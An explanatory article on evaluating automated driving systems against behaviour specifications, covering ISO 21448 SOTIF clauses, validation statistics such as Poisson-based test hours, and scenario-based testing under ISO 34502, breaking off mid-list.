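# Evaluating automated driving behaviour against a specification: what road-vehicle safety standards require

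## What is compared when a car's driving is evaluated?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole task of driving a road vehicle under stated conditions. Engineers and regulators evaluate an ADS by comparing its driving with a description of how it should drive. Developers work from a behaviour specification, a consistent set of requirements that state which manoeuvres the vehicle may or must perform under which conditions. The specification draws on traffic law and the expectations of other road users, but a car can satisfy it and still fall short of both. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), other standards bodies and the United Nations have issued documents on how to carry out the evaluation.

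### The driving task and who performs it

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) divides the driving task into five functions: steering, controlling speed, watching and responding to the surroundings, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle conspicuous with lights, signals or gestures. Choosing the destination and departure time is not part of the task.

SAE International, an association of engineers, sorts automated features into six levels according to who performs these functions. At Level 0 the driver does everything. At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both, but the driver still has to watch the road and respond. From Level 3 upwards the system also watches and responds, and the term ADS covers only these higher levels. A Level 3 system can hand the task back to a person who stays ready to take it. A Level 4 system that cannot continue has to handle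 the situation itself, for instance by stopping the car in a safe place. A Level 5 system does the same, with no limit on where or when it drives.

The levels describe the division of labour the designers intended and don't measure how well anyone does the job. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on. That person still has the role of driver but is neglecting it.

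Every automated feature below Level 5 has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions, such as road type, weather and speed, for which its developers designed it. For example, a feature might work only in dense motorway traffic or only inside a mapped part of one city. ISO notes in its definition of the ODD that "designed" means "specified", so the ODD is a written commitment by the developer. Leaving snow out of the ODD does not improve the car's driving in snow, but it makes the developer responsible for ensuring that the car does not drive itself in those conditions.

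Written behaviour requirements become necessary at the step from Level 2 to Level 3. Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024) explain in *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* that responsibility for manoeuvring through traffic then passes from the human driver to the system. Developers of an ADS have to make sure that the vehicle interacts safely with the surrounding traffic, whereas developers of driver assistance had to make sure that the system and its driver worked together safely.

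Traffic rules are often deliberately vague. This does little harm when a human is driving, because the driver interprets them on the spot. For an automated driving system, someone has to decide how to interpret them months or years earlier, for situations in which that person will not be present. Developers who don't write these choices down still make them in program code or in the selection of training data, where a reviewer will struggle to find or dispute them.

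### A pedestrian near a crossing

Salem and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a scenario. In this field, a scene is a snapshot of the road and everyone on it, and a scenario is a sequence of scenes together with the actions and events that connect them. An automated car approaches a pedestrian crossing on a German street, where blue signs and road markings identify the crossing under the traffic code. A pedestrian standing near it is about to cross. The first requirement that comes to mind is that the car shall stop and let the pedestrian go.

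That requirement seems incomplete once the scene changes slightly. Suppose the car's sensors detect only a person standing near the crossing. What would show that this person wants to cross, and what should the car assume if nothing does? What should it do if the person steps into the road a few metres to one side of the markings? It may be reasonable to expect an adult to wait there until the car has passed, but a child might believe that the right of way extends that far. Passengers might want the car to stop only if a collision is imminent, whereas the pedestrian might want it to slow early to show that it will yield. A parked van might hide the kerb, and in another country the signs and the law would differ.

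These questions are about what the car is supposed to do, so better cameras or faster computers would not answer them. Developers have to decide the answers before anyone can test whether the car's driving matches them.

### Wants, specification, system and road

Four things can differ at that crossing. The first is what society wants from the car, which is to obey the law, endanger nobody, and get its passengers where they are going. The second is the specification, which contains the developer's version of these wants, narrowed to specific manoeuvres under specific conditions. The third is how the built system behaves under those conditions, whether or not the developer intended it. The fourth is what happens on the road, which also depends on other people, since the pedestrian may wave the car on or the driver behind may brake too late. A car can therefore behave well and still be in a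 crash, or be unsafe and pass the same crossing for weeks without an incident.

Salem and colleagues use two terms from systems engineering to describe how society's wants become a specification. Stakeholder needs are what people and institutions expect. These expectations can be vague, ambiguous and in conflict. Stakeholder requirements are the consolidated version, clear enough for an engineer to check. Somebody has to make assumptions and trade-offs to turn needs into requirements, and an error at this point will pass into everything built afterwards.

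Verification compares the built system with the specification. Validas' *What Is Verification?*, a glossary entry from an industry supplier, defines it as confirming that a product, system or component meets its specified requirements. Suppose the specification requires the car to stop whenever a pedestrian stands within a metre of the kerb at a marked crossing. A test team can put a dummy there, run the car towards it in rain and at dusk, and record whether it stops, without having to judge whether one metre is a sensible distance.

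Validation compares the car's driving with criteria outside the specification. In ISO 21448, it means gaining enough confidence, through examination and tests, that the car will meet its acceptance criteria. An acceptance criterion sets how much remaining risk is tolerable. ISO's example is a rate of one accident per so many kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. The validation target is the evidence that would show the criterion to be met, such as a certain number of hours of driving without any hazardous behaviour. Both depend on the concept of unreasonable risk, which ISO defines as risk that is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts", so even a numerical target derives from a judgement about what society will tolerate.

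Reviewers can also compare the specification directly with what society wants, before any car exists. They might ask whether "within a metre of the kerb" covers a child running towards the crossing from a garden gate. Engineers usually count this as validation too, because it tests whether the requirements are the right ones. Monitoring after launch compares events on the road with the assumptions made during development. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, argue that this monitoring is unavoidable because no developer can foresee every situation. They call for a new evaluation and an update if the evidence shows that an assumption was wrong and that the developer underestimated the risk. In severe cases, they also want the fleet taken off the road.

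Practitioners often group verification and validation together as "V&V". ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025) covers them separately, with verification of the ADS in the chapter on safe design and validation in its own chapter.

### How a car can meet its specification and still be unsafe

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from a function that is badly specified or performs inadequately, even when nothing has broken. ISO defines "intended functionality" as "specified functionality", though the phrase could be read as what the designers wanted or what a sensible person would want from the car. If the specification is wrong, a car that follows it perfectly is still doing what ISO calls intended, and may be dangerous.

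ISO calls a wrong or incomplete specification that can contribute to hazardous behaviour an insufficiency of specification, or specification insufficiency. One of its examples is an adaptive cruise control whose specification incompletely defines the gap to the vehicle in front, so the car follows too closely. Another is an unusual road sign that the system cannot handle because the specification omits it. ISO separates these cases from performance insufficiencies, which are limits of technical capability such as the range of a sensor. Neither kind results in hazardous behaviour until a specific feature of a scenario, called a triggering condition, sets it off.

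Nolte and colleagues illustrate the whole mechanism with a hypothetical case. An automated car drives down a city street past a row of parked vehicles. Its ODD includes parked vehicles and pedestrians, but the specification has no entry for the hidden areas between vehicles from which a pedestrian might emerge. The car therefore keeps to its lane at a speed that would be fine on an open street. A pedestrian steps out, and the car cannot brake in time. The specification insufficiency is the missing entry for hidden areas, and the triggering condition is a pedestrian in one of those areas.

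No component fails in this example. Verification would not have found the problem either, because a tester who derives every test from the specification will never include a hidden pedestrian, however many tests they write. Validation might find it if the test drives or simulations happen to include such a person. Nolte and colleagues propose to repair the specification by adding hidden areas to the system's description of the world and requiring the system to be able to respond to road users in them. They stress that the cause of the risk does not depend on how the developer builds the system. If machine learning handles perception and decisions, the training data will have the same gap and would need labelled examples of hidden areas. Because the case is invented, it shows how such a gap causes harm but not how often real specifications contain one.

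A car can also fail a verification test without endangering anyone, for example by stopping half a metre beyond the specified point at an empty crossing. Passing or failing shows only whether the car conformed to its specification, and any conclusion about safety requires a further argument.

### Standards, regulations and a company's own specification

Three kinds of document are relevant to the evaluation, and they differ in who has to follow them. A voluntary standard records what a committee of experts has agreed, and companies choose whether to use it. In the foreword to ISO/SAE International's definitions, SAE calls their use "entirely voluntary". Companies still have a legal reason to follow standards, because, as Nolte and colleagues note, product laws typically require development in line with the state of the art, which standards help to define.

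A binding regulation has legal force in the countries that apply it, and a manufacturer must comply with it to get a vehicle approved. A company's design specification is an internal document that applies to only one product, but the developer has to decide there what that car does about the pedestrian. Salem and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 gives no method for writing that part of the specification.

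| Document | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Voluntary standard | Functional safety: hazards from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard | SOTIF: hazards from poor specification or inadequate performance, with nothing broken |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Voluntary technical specification | Design, verification, validation and operation of a safe ADS |
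| ISO 34502 | Voluntary standard | A process for evaluating safety by means of scenarios |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard | The safety case for an autonomous product: a structured argument, with evidence, that it is safe enough for a stated use |
| IEEE 2846 | Voluntary standard | Minimum assumptions about the movements of other road users, for use in safety models |
| UN Regulation 157 | Binding where countries apply it | Approval of automated lane-keeping systems |
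| UN Regulation 185 | Binding where countries apply it, once in force | Approval of vehicles with regard to their ADS |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Common rules for countries to write into their own law | Twin of UN Regulation 185 |

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 complement each other. The older ISO 26262 series assumes that the intended functionality is safe and deals with faults that make the car depart from it. ISO 21448 assumes that developers have dealt with those faults and examines the intended functionality itself. ISO published ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, in June 2022, and its catalogue page lists the standard as due for revision. ISO/TS 5083 replaced an earlier technical report, ISO/TR 4804, in April 2025.

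The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes common rules for vehicles, adopted the two newest entries in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they were expected to take effect in about a month, but the legal procedure for Regulation 185 is slower. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the regulation would count as adopted, and enter into force, unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying 1958 agreement objected within six months. That period is still running in December 2026 and ends in late January 2027. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a separate 1998 agreement, whose parties may incorporate it into domestic legislation, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains (GRVA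 is the UN working party that drafted both texts).

In March 2026, a co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum that both drafts rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and its reporting once vehicles are in service (session records in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). An authority that applies these drafts will therefore have to examine the manufacturer's own account of how the car should behave, as well as the car.

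## What does ISO 21448 require of the evaluation?

Engineers who apply ISO 26262 look for malfunctions, such as a random chip failure or a programming error, and assume that the designed behaviour is safe. ISO 21448 covers cases where that assumption is wrong, or where technology that is working properly cannot deliver the designed behaviour in every situation.

ISO gives the example of a car on a motorway whose emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes, although no part has failed. ISO concedes that one could class such a weakness as a systematic fault, a category that ISO 26262 already covers, but treats the two separately because the remedies differ.

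A "functional insufficiency" is either a specification insufficiency or a performance insufficiency, and it can affect the whole vehicle or a single element. When a triggering condition exposes a functional insufficiency in one element, the result is an "output insufficiency", such as a camera system reporting a vehicle where there is only a sign. In some designs, that error is enough to make the car brake. In others, the car brakes only if the radar also makes a matching error, and ISO calls this case a multiple-point functional insufficiency.

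The standard also covers foreseeable misuse. A driver who switches on a motorway feature in a town may directly cause hazardous behaviour, and a driver who falls asleep while using a Level 2 system leaves nobody to correct the system. Cyberattacks and deliberate abuse of a feature are out of scope. The 2021 draft also excluded compliance with traffic law, except where breaking the law could create a hazard. The published scope omits this exclusion, but the standard still concerns only harm to people, so a harmless traffic offence is not in itself a SOTIF problem.

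ISO sells the 181-page standard for 227 Swiss francs. A second edition is at an early stage. According to *Road vehicles*, the project page of the German standards institute DIN, work on it began on 14 October 2025, and ISO began studying a working draft on 3 July 2026. The draft has the same scope as the 2022 edition, which remains in force and is the source of the clause numbers used here.

### Four areas of scenarios

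ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas according to whether the developers know of them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) describes what the standard expects for the two hazardous areas. Developers evaluate the known hazardous scenarios (area 2) and change the function until the risk from them is acceptable. For the unknown hazardous scenarios (area 3), they test widely enough to show that few such encounters remain. A scenario that testers discover moves from area 3 to area 2, and a successful redesign moves it out of the hazardous areas.

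The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. One common scenario with severe consequences can matter more than a thousand rare ones. Which area a scenario falls in also depends on the car, because a low sun behind a road sign may be hazardous for one camera but not for another.

The evaluation depends on what "hazardous behaviour" means, but *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) points out that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines the phrase, and that the terms one might use to define it already depend on it. The paper suggests "behaviour of the functionality which can lead to a hazard", with a hazard being any potential source of harm. This still leaves open whether half a second of needless braking counts. ISO's notes allow developers to settle this with physical parameters, such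 as a threshold of deceleration and duration, and the choice directly affects how many events a test records.

### From specification to test plan

The standard contains few requirements. Putze and colleagues found that "shall", the word that marks a requirement, occurs only in the objectives at the head of each clause, and that these objectives are rather abstract. The rest is guidance on how to meet them. A developer complies by achieving the objectives and documenting the proof in what ISO calls work products. Clauses 6, 7 and 9 do not require developers to quantify risk, although most of the examples are numerical.

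| Clause | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Specification and design | The planned function; later, changes from Clause 8 | A description of the function, the system and its known limits |
| 6 Hazards | The specification | Hazardous behaviours and acceptance criteria |
| 7 Insufficiencies and triggering conditions | The specification and the hazards | Potential causes, and a judgement on whether the car's response is acceptable |
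| 8 Functional modifications | Responses judged unacceptable | A changed function, which returns to Clause 5 |
| 9 Verification and validation strategy | Acceptance criteria and the results of the analysis | Test methods, validation targets and a justified amount of testing |
| 10 Known scenarios | Known scenarios and their targets | Test results and an evaluation of the remaining known risk |
| 11 Unknown scenarios | Wide or representative testing, with its targets | Validation results and an evaluation of the remaining unknown risk |
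| 12 Achievement of the SOTIF | The work products of all the earlier clauses | A safety argument and a recommendation on release |

The behaviour specification belongs in Clause 5. ISO 21448 calls the requirements at this level the "vehicle-level SOTIF strategy" (Clause 3.34). These are the requirements for the intended functionality of the whole vehicle, which developers use to support design, verification and validation. Salem and colleagues observe that the definition leaves room for a specification of behaviour.

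Under Clause 6 of ISO 21448, developers look for the harm that the specified function could do. ISO 26262 grades each hazard by severity, by exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters) and by controllability (whether the people involved can still avoid the harm). ISO 21448 replaces these grades with two yes-or-no judgements. The developer documents the reason and sets a hazard aside if it cannot injure anyone or if people can generally control it. Needless emergency braking cannot be set aside, because the driver behind may be unable to stop and the collision may injure someone. Putze and colleagues regard the simplification as a step backwards from ISO 26262 and criticise ISO 21448 for giving no general reason for it.

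Each hazardous behaviour that survives this filter needs an acceptance criterion. ISO lists several rationales for choosing one:

- The new system should be at least as good overall as a comparable existing one (known by its French initials, GAMAB).
- The harm it prevents should outweigh the harm it causes (positive risk balance).
- The developer should reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable (ALARP).
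- The added risk should be small beside the death rate from natural causes in the healthiest age group (minimal endogenous mortality).

These can lead to different figures for the same car, and the standard permits others.

An annex to the standard gives a worked example for emergency braking, which Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reconstruct in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. The criterion is that needless braking must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. Developers divide the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions to get the average distance per collision. If a country's traffic covered 600 billion kilometres and produced 300,000 such collisions, the system could brake needlessly at most once every two million kilometres. A safety factor can make this limit stricter.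 Betschinske and colleagues note that the comparison is strict because most needless braking causes no collision, but also lenient because emergency braking does not prevent all the rear-end collisions counted.

Under Clause 7, developers search for possible causes of harm, namely potential insufficiencies and triggering conditions in the planning algorithms, the sensors and actuators, and the ways people might misuse the function. They can draw on expert knowledge, accident records and experience with earlier vehicles. Putze and colleagues give the example of plates of ice on the roof of a truck. An automated car whose sensors cannot properly detect the truck's load may follow too closely, which is a performance insufficiency. A car that does detect the falling ice may swerve into the next lane because its evasive manoeuvre is badly specified.

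How often a triggering condition occurs is different from how often it occurs where it can hurt someone. Suppose a car brakes needlessly at one type of sign, and this causes harm only if another vehicle is close behind. If such signs stand mostly at busy junctions, the sign and the following vehicle coincide far more often than their separate frequencies would suggest. Developers who argue from low exposure have to account for this dependence.

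The clause ends with a judgement on whether safety is achievable with the function as it stands. For a positive judgement, the remaining risk must be below the acceptance criteria, and there must be "no known scenario that could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users". The second condition means a developer cannot use a low average risk to excuse a car that is known to be dangerous to a particular group, such as wheelchair users.

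If the judgement is negative, developers can, under Clause 8, improve the system, restrict the function (for instance, by lowering its top speed), hand control to a person, or make misuse harder. They then update the specification and begin again at Clause 5, since a remedy can create a new hazard. For example, requiring stronger evidence before an emergency brake activates will make it brake less often for signs, but may also make it brake less often for pedestrians.

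Once the analysis suggests that the design is safe enough, Clause 9 requires a plan for demonstrating that it is. The plan assigns methods and validation targets, justifies the amount of testing for each method, and must cover the relevant scenarios sufficiently. One criterion may need several targets. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) proposes tracing every root cause of a hazard to a class of scenarios, each with its own required coverage and statistical confidence, so that a reviewer can see which tests address which hazard.

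### Clause 10: the known scenarios

Clause 10 is mostly about verification, but Salem and colleagues cite Clause 10.1 for the point that developers must also evaluate hazardous behaviour that results from the specified behaviour itself. For example, the earlier requirement says that a car must stop whenever a pedestrian stands within a metre of the kerb at a marked crossing. In a test with a child running towards the road from three metres away, the car might keep its speed, exactly as specified. It would pass a conformity check, but under Clause 10.1 the evaluators must also record a hazard, and the remedy is to change the requirement.

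This works only for scenarios that the Clause 7 analysis has identified. For these, the clause covers sensing, planning and action in turn, each in its own subclause, before the test of the whole system.

**Sensing (10.3).** The evaluators use known scenarios, especially those with potential triggering conditions such as glare or spray, to check whether the car perceives its surroundings well enough for safe driving. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) arranges the task under three needs: criteria and metrics, test scenarios, and reference data that show what was really there. The reference data are hard to get. ISO remarks that a complete and objective scene can exist only in simulation, because on a real road every record comes from sensors with errors of their own. A test team must also decide which errors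 matter, since misplacing a parked car by twenty centimetres is trivial on a wide road but serious in a narrow lane.

**Planning (10.4).** This test checks the choice of manoeuvre. A team can give the planning software a correct description of the scene, so that any dangerous decision must come from the planner or the rules it follows. In the ice example, the planner would receive the exact positions of the falling plates and the car in the next lane. If it still steered into that car, better sensors would not prevent the collision. This is the most direct check of the "driving policy", ISO's term for the strategy and rules that define acceptable actions at the vehicle level.

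**Actuation (10.5).** A plan is safe only if the car can carry it out. ISO 21448 lists limited actuation as an example of performance insufficiency. An actuation test gives the vehicle a command, such as to brake at a given rate, and measures what the vehicle does. Even when its brakes have no fault, a fully loaded car on a wet slope may need several metres more to stop than the planner assumed.

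**The integrated system (10.6).** Some hazards appear only when the parts work together. A slightly late detection, a slightly optimistic plan and a slightly slow brake could each pass separately but together cause a collision. The techniques that ISO mentions for the verification and validation phase include deliberately injecting triggering conditions, testing on tracks, and "in the loop" testing, which connects real software or hardware to a simulated environment.

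**The remaining risk (10.7).** The evaluators now combine the results with the frequency of each scenario. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, the risk from known hazardous scenarios is not unreasonable if their probability meets the validation targets. Suppose that in low sun the car brakes needlessly on one in fifty approaches to a certain sign, and that a typical car encounters this combination of sun and sign once in 10,000 hours. The evaluators would then compare a rate of one needless braking in 500,000 hours with the target. The standard therefore allows some known hazardous scenarios to remain at release if they are rare or mild enough, subject to the condition about specific road users.

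Test teams can measure the "one in fifty" themselves, but the "once in 10,000 hours" has to come from knowledge of real traffic. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, argue that only data from customers' own cars will be representative enough, because fixed roadside observation captures too little. If they are right, a manufacturer with a large connected fleet would have a considerable advantage in making the safety argument.

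### Clauses 11 and 12: unknown scenarios and release

Clause 11 requires developers to show that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria "with sufficient confidence". Developers cannot write tests for scenarios nobody has thought of, but they can drive a fleet on ordinary roads, where it meets all kinds of scenarios at roughly their natural frequency, including those nobody has listed. If the fleet drives long enough without hazardous behaviour, the unknown hazardous scenarios must be rare in total.

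Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, count sixteen suggested methods for evaluating this remaining risk. Some, such as long-term fleet tests, estimate how often things go wrong. Others search for failures, for example by varying the speeds and positions in a scenario, systematically or at random, to find combinations the car cannot handle. Searches are good at uncovering problems, but a search that finds none does not give a failure rate unless the team also knows how common its scenarios are in traffic. Birkemeyer and colleagues add that the standard supplies no metric for how completely a set of scenarios covers the real world, and no method for measuring the size of the hazardous set.

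Under Clause 12, reviewers examine the work products of all the earlier steps, and the developer provides an argument that the SOTIF has been achieved. This argument is the basis for a recommendation on release. If unreasonable risk remains, the function has to change and the loop starts again. Before release, the developer must also have defined a process for monitoring the car in use, which Clause 13 covers.

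The standard sets no fixed value for "sufficient", so the recommendation depends heavily on choices the developer made under Clauses 6 and 9. Two companies could both follow every clause, yet one could require ten times as much evidence as the other. An outside reviewer can't conclude much from the test results without first examining the reasons for the criterion and the confidence level.

### A validation target in numbers

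If an acceptance criterion allows at most one hazardous event per ten million hours, how many hours without such an event would show that a car meets it?

The annex to ISO 21448 treats events as a Poisson process, the standard model for rare events that occur independently at a constant average rate. If the true rate is λ events per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The evaluators look for the rate at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance:

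e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T.

This is the 95% upper bound on the event rate after T hours without an event. Setting it equal to one in ten million gives T ≈ 30 million hours. A thousand cars driving day and night would need almost three and a half years. At an average of 50 kilometres an hour they would cover 1.5 billion kilometres.

The 95% means that a car at the limit, or worse, will pass the test at most one time in twenty. A car that passes does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on what the evaluators had reason to believe before the test.

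A car that meets the criterion can still fail the test. A car with half the permitted event rate has only a 22% chance of driving 30 million hours without an event, and even one with a tenth of the permitted rate fails about a quarter of the time. A developer who wants to be reasonably sure of passing therefore needs a car much safer than the criterion requires.

Confidence has a price, which the following figures show in millions of hours for the same criterion.

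| Confidence | No event permitted | One event permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 11 | 23 |
| 95% | 30 | 47 |
| 99% | 46 | 66 |

Betschinske and colleagues report that ISO 21448 uses a 67% confidence level in its example but does not prescribe a level. A developer could therefore cut the testing burden by almost two thirds just by moving from 95% to 67%. They warn that others may see this as negligence if the developer has no good reason for it.

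If the test permits no events and one occurs after 25 million hours, the car has failed. Depending on how severe the event could have been, the developers have to modify the system, and then they start a new test from zero. Continuing to 47 million hours and applying the one-event column is valid only if the team chose that column at the outset. If the team allows itself this second chance after seeing the first result, a car exactly at the limit passes about 7.6% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Sequential testing permits continuous evaluation under rules fixed in advance. Its main benefit is that an event need not reset the count to zero, but it seldom shortens the test in the best case.

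The calculation also rests on assumptions that real driving can violate:

- The event rate stays constant and events are independent. A week of freezing fog could produce several events with one cause.
- The test driving resembles later use in its roads, weather and traffic. Thirty million hours in Arizona would say little about snow.
- The evaluators notice every event, including needless braking that hit nobody.
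- The car remains the same throughout.

The last of these is the most awkward for a product that receives regular software updates, because strictly the hours count only for the version that drove them. Betschinske and colleagues describe a common workaround in which engineers replay recorded sensor data through the new software and look for hazardous reactions. This can replace a new road test if the engineers have validated the replay and only the software has changed. Replay suits an emergency brake better than a full driving system, because a recording cannot show how other drivers would have responded if the new software had steered differently. After a hardware change, the full requirement applies again, because a camera with a different resolution or in a different position produces different data.

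### How developers reduce the burden

The largest saving usually comes from counting something more frequent than harm. Most needless braking injures nobody, so the tolerable rate of braking is higher than the tolerable rate of injury. ISO 21448 expresses this as a product:

A = R × P(exposure) × P(no control) × P(severity).

A is the acceptable rate of harm and R the acceptable rate of the hazardous behaviour. The three probabilities are, in order, that the behaviour occurs where it could do harm, that nobody then averts the harm, and that the harm is as severe as the criterion specifies. Suppose that in one of every ten cases of needless braking a vehicle is close behind, that its driver fails to avoid a collision in one of five such cases, and that half of these collisions injure someone. The three probabilities multiply to 0.01. A limit of one injury per ten million hours then allows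 one needless braking per 100,000 hours, and the test requires 300,000 event-free hours instead of 30 million. A hundred cars could drive that in 300 days at ten hours a day.

Putze and colleagues find three faults in the formula. First, each probability should depend on everything earlier in the chain, but the standard's notation omits some of these dependencies. Second, the formula covers only one hazardous behaviour, but several may lead to the same injury and must then share the permitted total. The third fault, which matters most for automated driving, is that the standard's example takes the probabilities as known from field data, although they can depend on the car. If the car in the example operates only in traffic jams, somebody is nearly always close behind, so the first probability rises from one in ten to almost one and the test grows back to about three million hours. Developers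 have to justify or validate each probability for their own system before they can claim the reduction.

The team can also split the rate of hazardous behaviour into how often a situation arises and how often the car mishandles it. Traffic data might supply the first figure and staged encounters the second. If the team establishes each figure with 97.5% confidence, it can have at least 95% confidence in the combined rate. Splitting the rate does not reduce the testing needed if both figures have to come from the same road test.

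Redundancy can reduce the required testing even further if the sensing channels fail independently. Two independent channels that each miss one pedestrian in a thousand would both miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. A team can test each channel for the one-in-a-thousand rate with about 3,000 error-free encounters, instead of testing the combined system with three million. But heavy rain can blind a camera and a laser scanner together, and when channels share a weakness like this, their miss rates can't simply be multiplied.

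Bayesian statistics can formally credit earlier evidence, such as experience with a previous model, but the result depends strongly on the starting assumption. A flat assumption, which favours no rate over another, still gives 30 million hours. Jeffreys' prior, a widely used alternative, gives about 19 million from the same spotless record. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat assumption until there is an accepted method for turning prior knowledge into numbers. They are more hopeful about extreme value analysis, which estimates the frequency of collisions from the distribution of near misses. In published trials it needed much less driving than waiting for collisions did, though the estimates varied with how the researchers defined a near miss.

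Most of the field expects to rely mainly on scenario-based testing, in simulation or on a track, for automated driving. Its results cannot be converted directly into hours on the road, because that requires knowing how common each scenario is and what the set leaves out. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways of reducing test driving, including scenario-based testing, and concluded that none could fully replace test driving. They also quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083 which suggested that a Level 3 system needs about as much real-world test driving as a current Level 2 system. Citing earlier work, they add that deriving the test distance for higher levels of automation in the same way as for Level 2 would give an infeasible target.

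## How are test scenarios chosen?

A test fleet may drive for months before another vehicle cuts in dangerously close. In scenario-based testing, engineers stage the cut-in themselves, as often as they like and with any gap they choose. They must justify their choice of situations, since a car that passes a thousand easy tests may still be dangerous.

ISO covers the method in several standards that share the title *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*. ISO 34503 (2023) explains how to describe the operating conditions, ISO 34502 (2022) sets out the evaluation process, and ISO 34505 (2025) covers ranking scenarios and turning them into tests.

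### One cut-in, from description to verdict

Developers begin with the ODD. ISO 34503 divides its conditions into three groups: scenery (anything with a fixed location, from lanes to traffic lights), environmental conditions (such as weather, light and data connection), and dynamic elements (other traffic and the car itself). A developer who includes a broad condition also includes everything under it, so an ODD that lists rain without a limit covers cloudbursts. If the car can handle only light rain, the developer has to state that limit, which is 2.5 millimetres an hour in ISO's example. Conditions can also depend on each other. In another of ISO's examples, the car may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain.

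Each limit of the operational design domain (ODD) calls for tests on both sides. ISO recommends checking that the system works inside the ODD, responds correctly when it crosses the boundary, and does not switch on outside the ODD.

Next, the team combines part of the ODD with the behaviour of the car and of other road users. Betschinske and colleagues, following earlier research, describe the resulting scenarios at three main levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in ordinary language. For example, an automated car is driving on a dry motorway, and a slower car from the next lane moves in ahead of it. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range. A concrete scenario sets one value for each parameter. The figures below are invented.

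| | Logical scenario | Concrete case A | Concrete case B | Concrete case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | 80–130 km/h | 110 km/h | 110 km/h | 110 km/h |
| Speed of the other car | 60–110 km/h | 90 km/h | 70 km/h | 70 km/h |
| Gap as the other car enters the lane | 5–60 m | 20 m | 20 m | 8 m |
| Sideways speed of the other car | 0.5–1.5 m/s | 1 m/s | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Time to collision | | 3.6 s | 1.8 s | 0.7 s |
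| Braking needed after a one-second delay | | 1.1 m/s² | 6.9 m/s² | Too late |

The time to collision is the gap divided by the difference in speed, which is how long the cars have until impact if neither changes speed. Case A requires gentle braking, and case B requires something close to an emergency stop. In case C the cars collide before the brakes act. Sideways speed also affects how much warning the automated car gets, although it is not in the formula. *Improvement of Collision Avoidance in Cut-In Maneuvers Using Time-to-Collision Metrics* (2025) points out that a larger sideways distance gives a car more time to react. At 1 m/s, a car that starts a metre from the lane line reaches it in one second, so the automated car gets one second's warning.

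Developers need data about real traffic to set the ranges. ISO 34505 lists sources such as recordings of ordinary driving, crash databases, drone measurements and experience gained while developing the system.

Ten values for each of the four parameters would give 10,000 concrete scenarios, and adding three more parameters, such as light, road grip and vehicle load, would give ten million. Teams therefore test a sample. Betschinske and colleagues note that a fine grid requires more tests, while a coarse one relies on the assumption that the car's behaviour changes smoothly between the points. A car that copes with gaps of 10 and 15 metres will probably cope with 12, unless the other car's rear lights fall outside the camera's view at that distance.

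*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes choosing test scenarios in two stages. The team first builds a small set in which every combination of a few influential factors appears at least once, such as every pairing of gap and road surface. It then adds tests at random, favouring conditions common in traffic. These combinations are easy to count, but *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites researchers who object that such methods offer no systematic way to determine meaningful coverage.

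ISO 34505 defines a test case as a set of inputs, steps, platforms and expected results for a particular objective, so a concrete scenario alone is not a test. The expected results include the criteria for passing. If the criterion for the cut-in were "no contact", any car with a one-second delay would fail case C. Evaluators often use a reference driver model to decide which collisions the car has to avoid.

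Once a test has been run, ISO 34505 requires comparing the test as executed with the test as specified. *Toward a Full-Stack Co-Simulation Platform for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) shows why. It tested Apollo, an open-source driving system, in a simulation of a cut-in taken from a traffic dataset. The gap was 7 metres in the dataset but about 36 metres in the simulation, because Apollo detected the other vehicle and slowed down. Slowing early may be good driving, but the run did not test a cut-in at 7 metres.

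### The ISO process and the wider safety argument

ISO 34502 arranges these activities into seven steps:

1. Set the safety test objectives. An objective can be a maximum rate of some hazardous behaviour, or the ability to prevent every accident that a competent and careful human driver could prevent.
2. Specify the relevant scenario space, meaning the whole range of situations to consider.
3. Identify critical scenarios in that space.
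4. Derive test scenarios that cover the space.
5. Choose concrete scenarios and assign each to simulation, a track or a road.
6. Run the tests.
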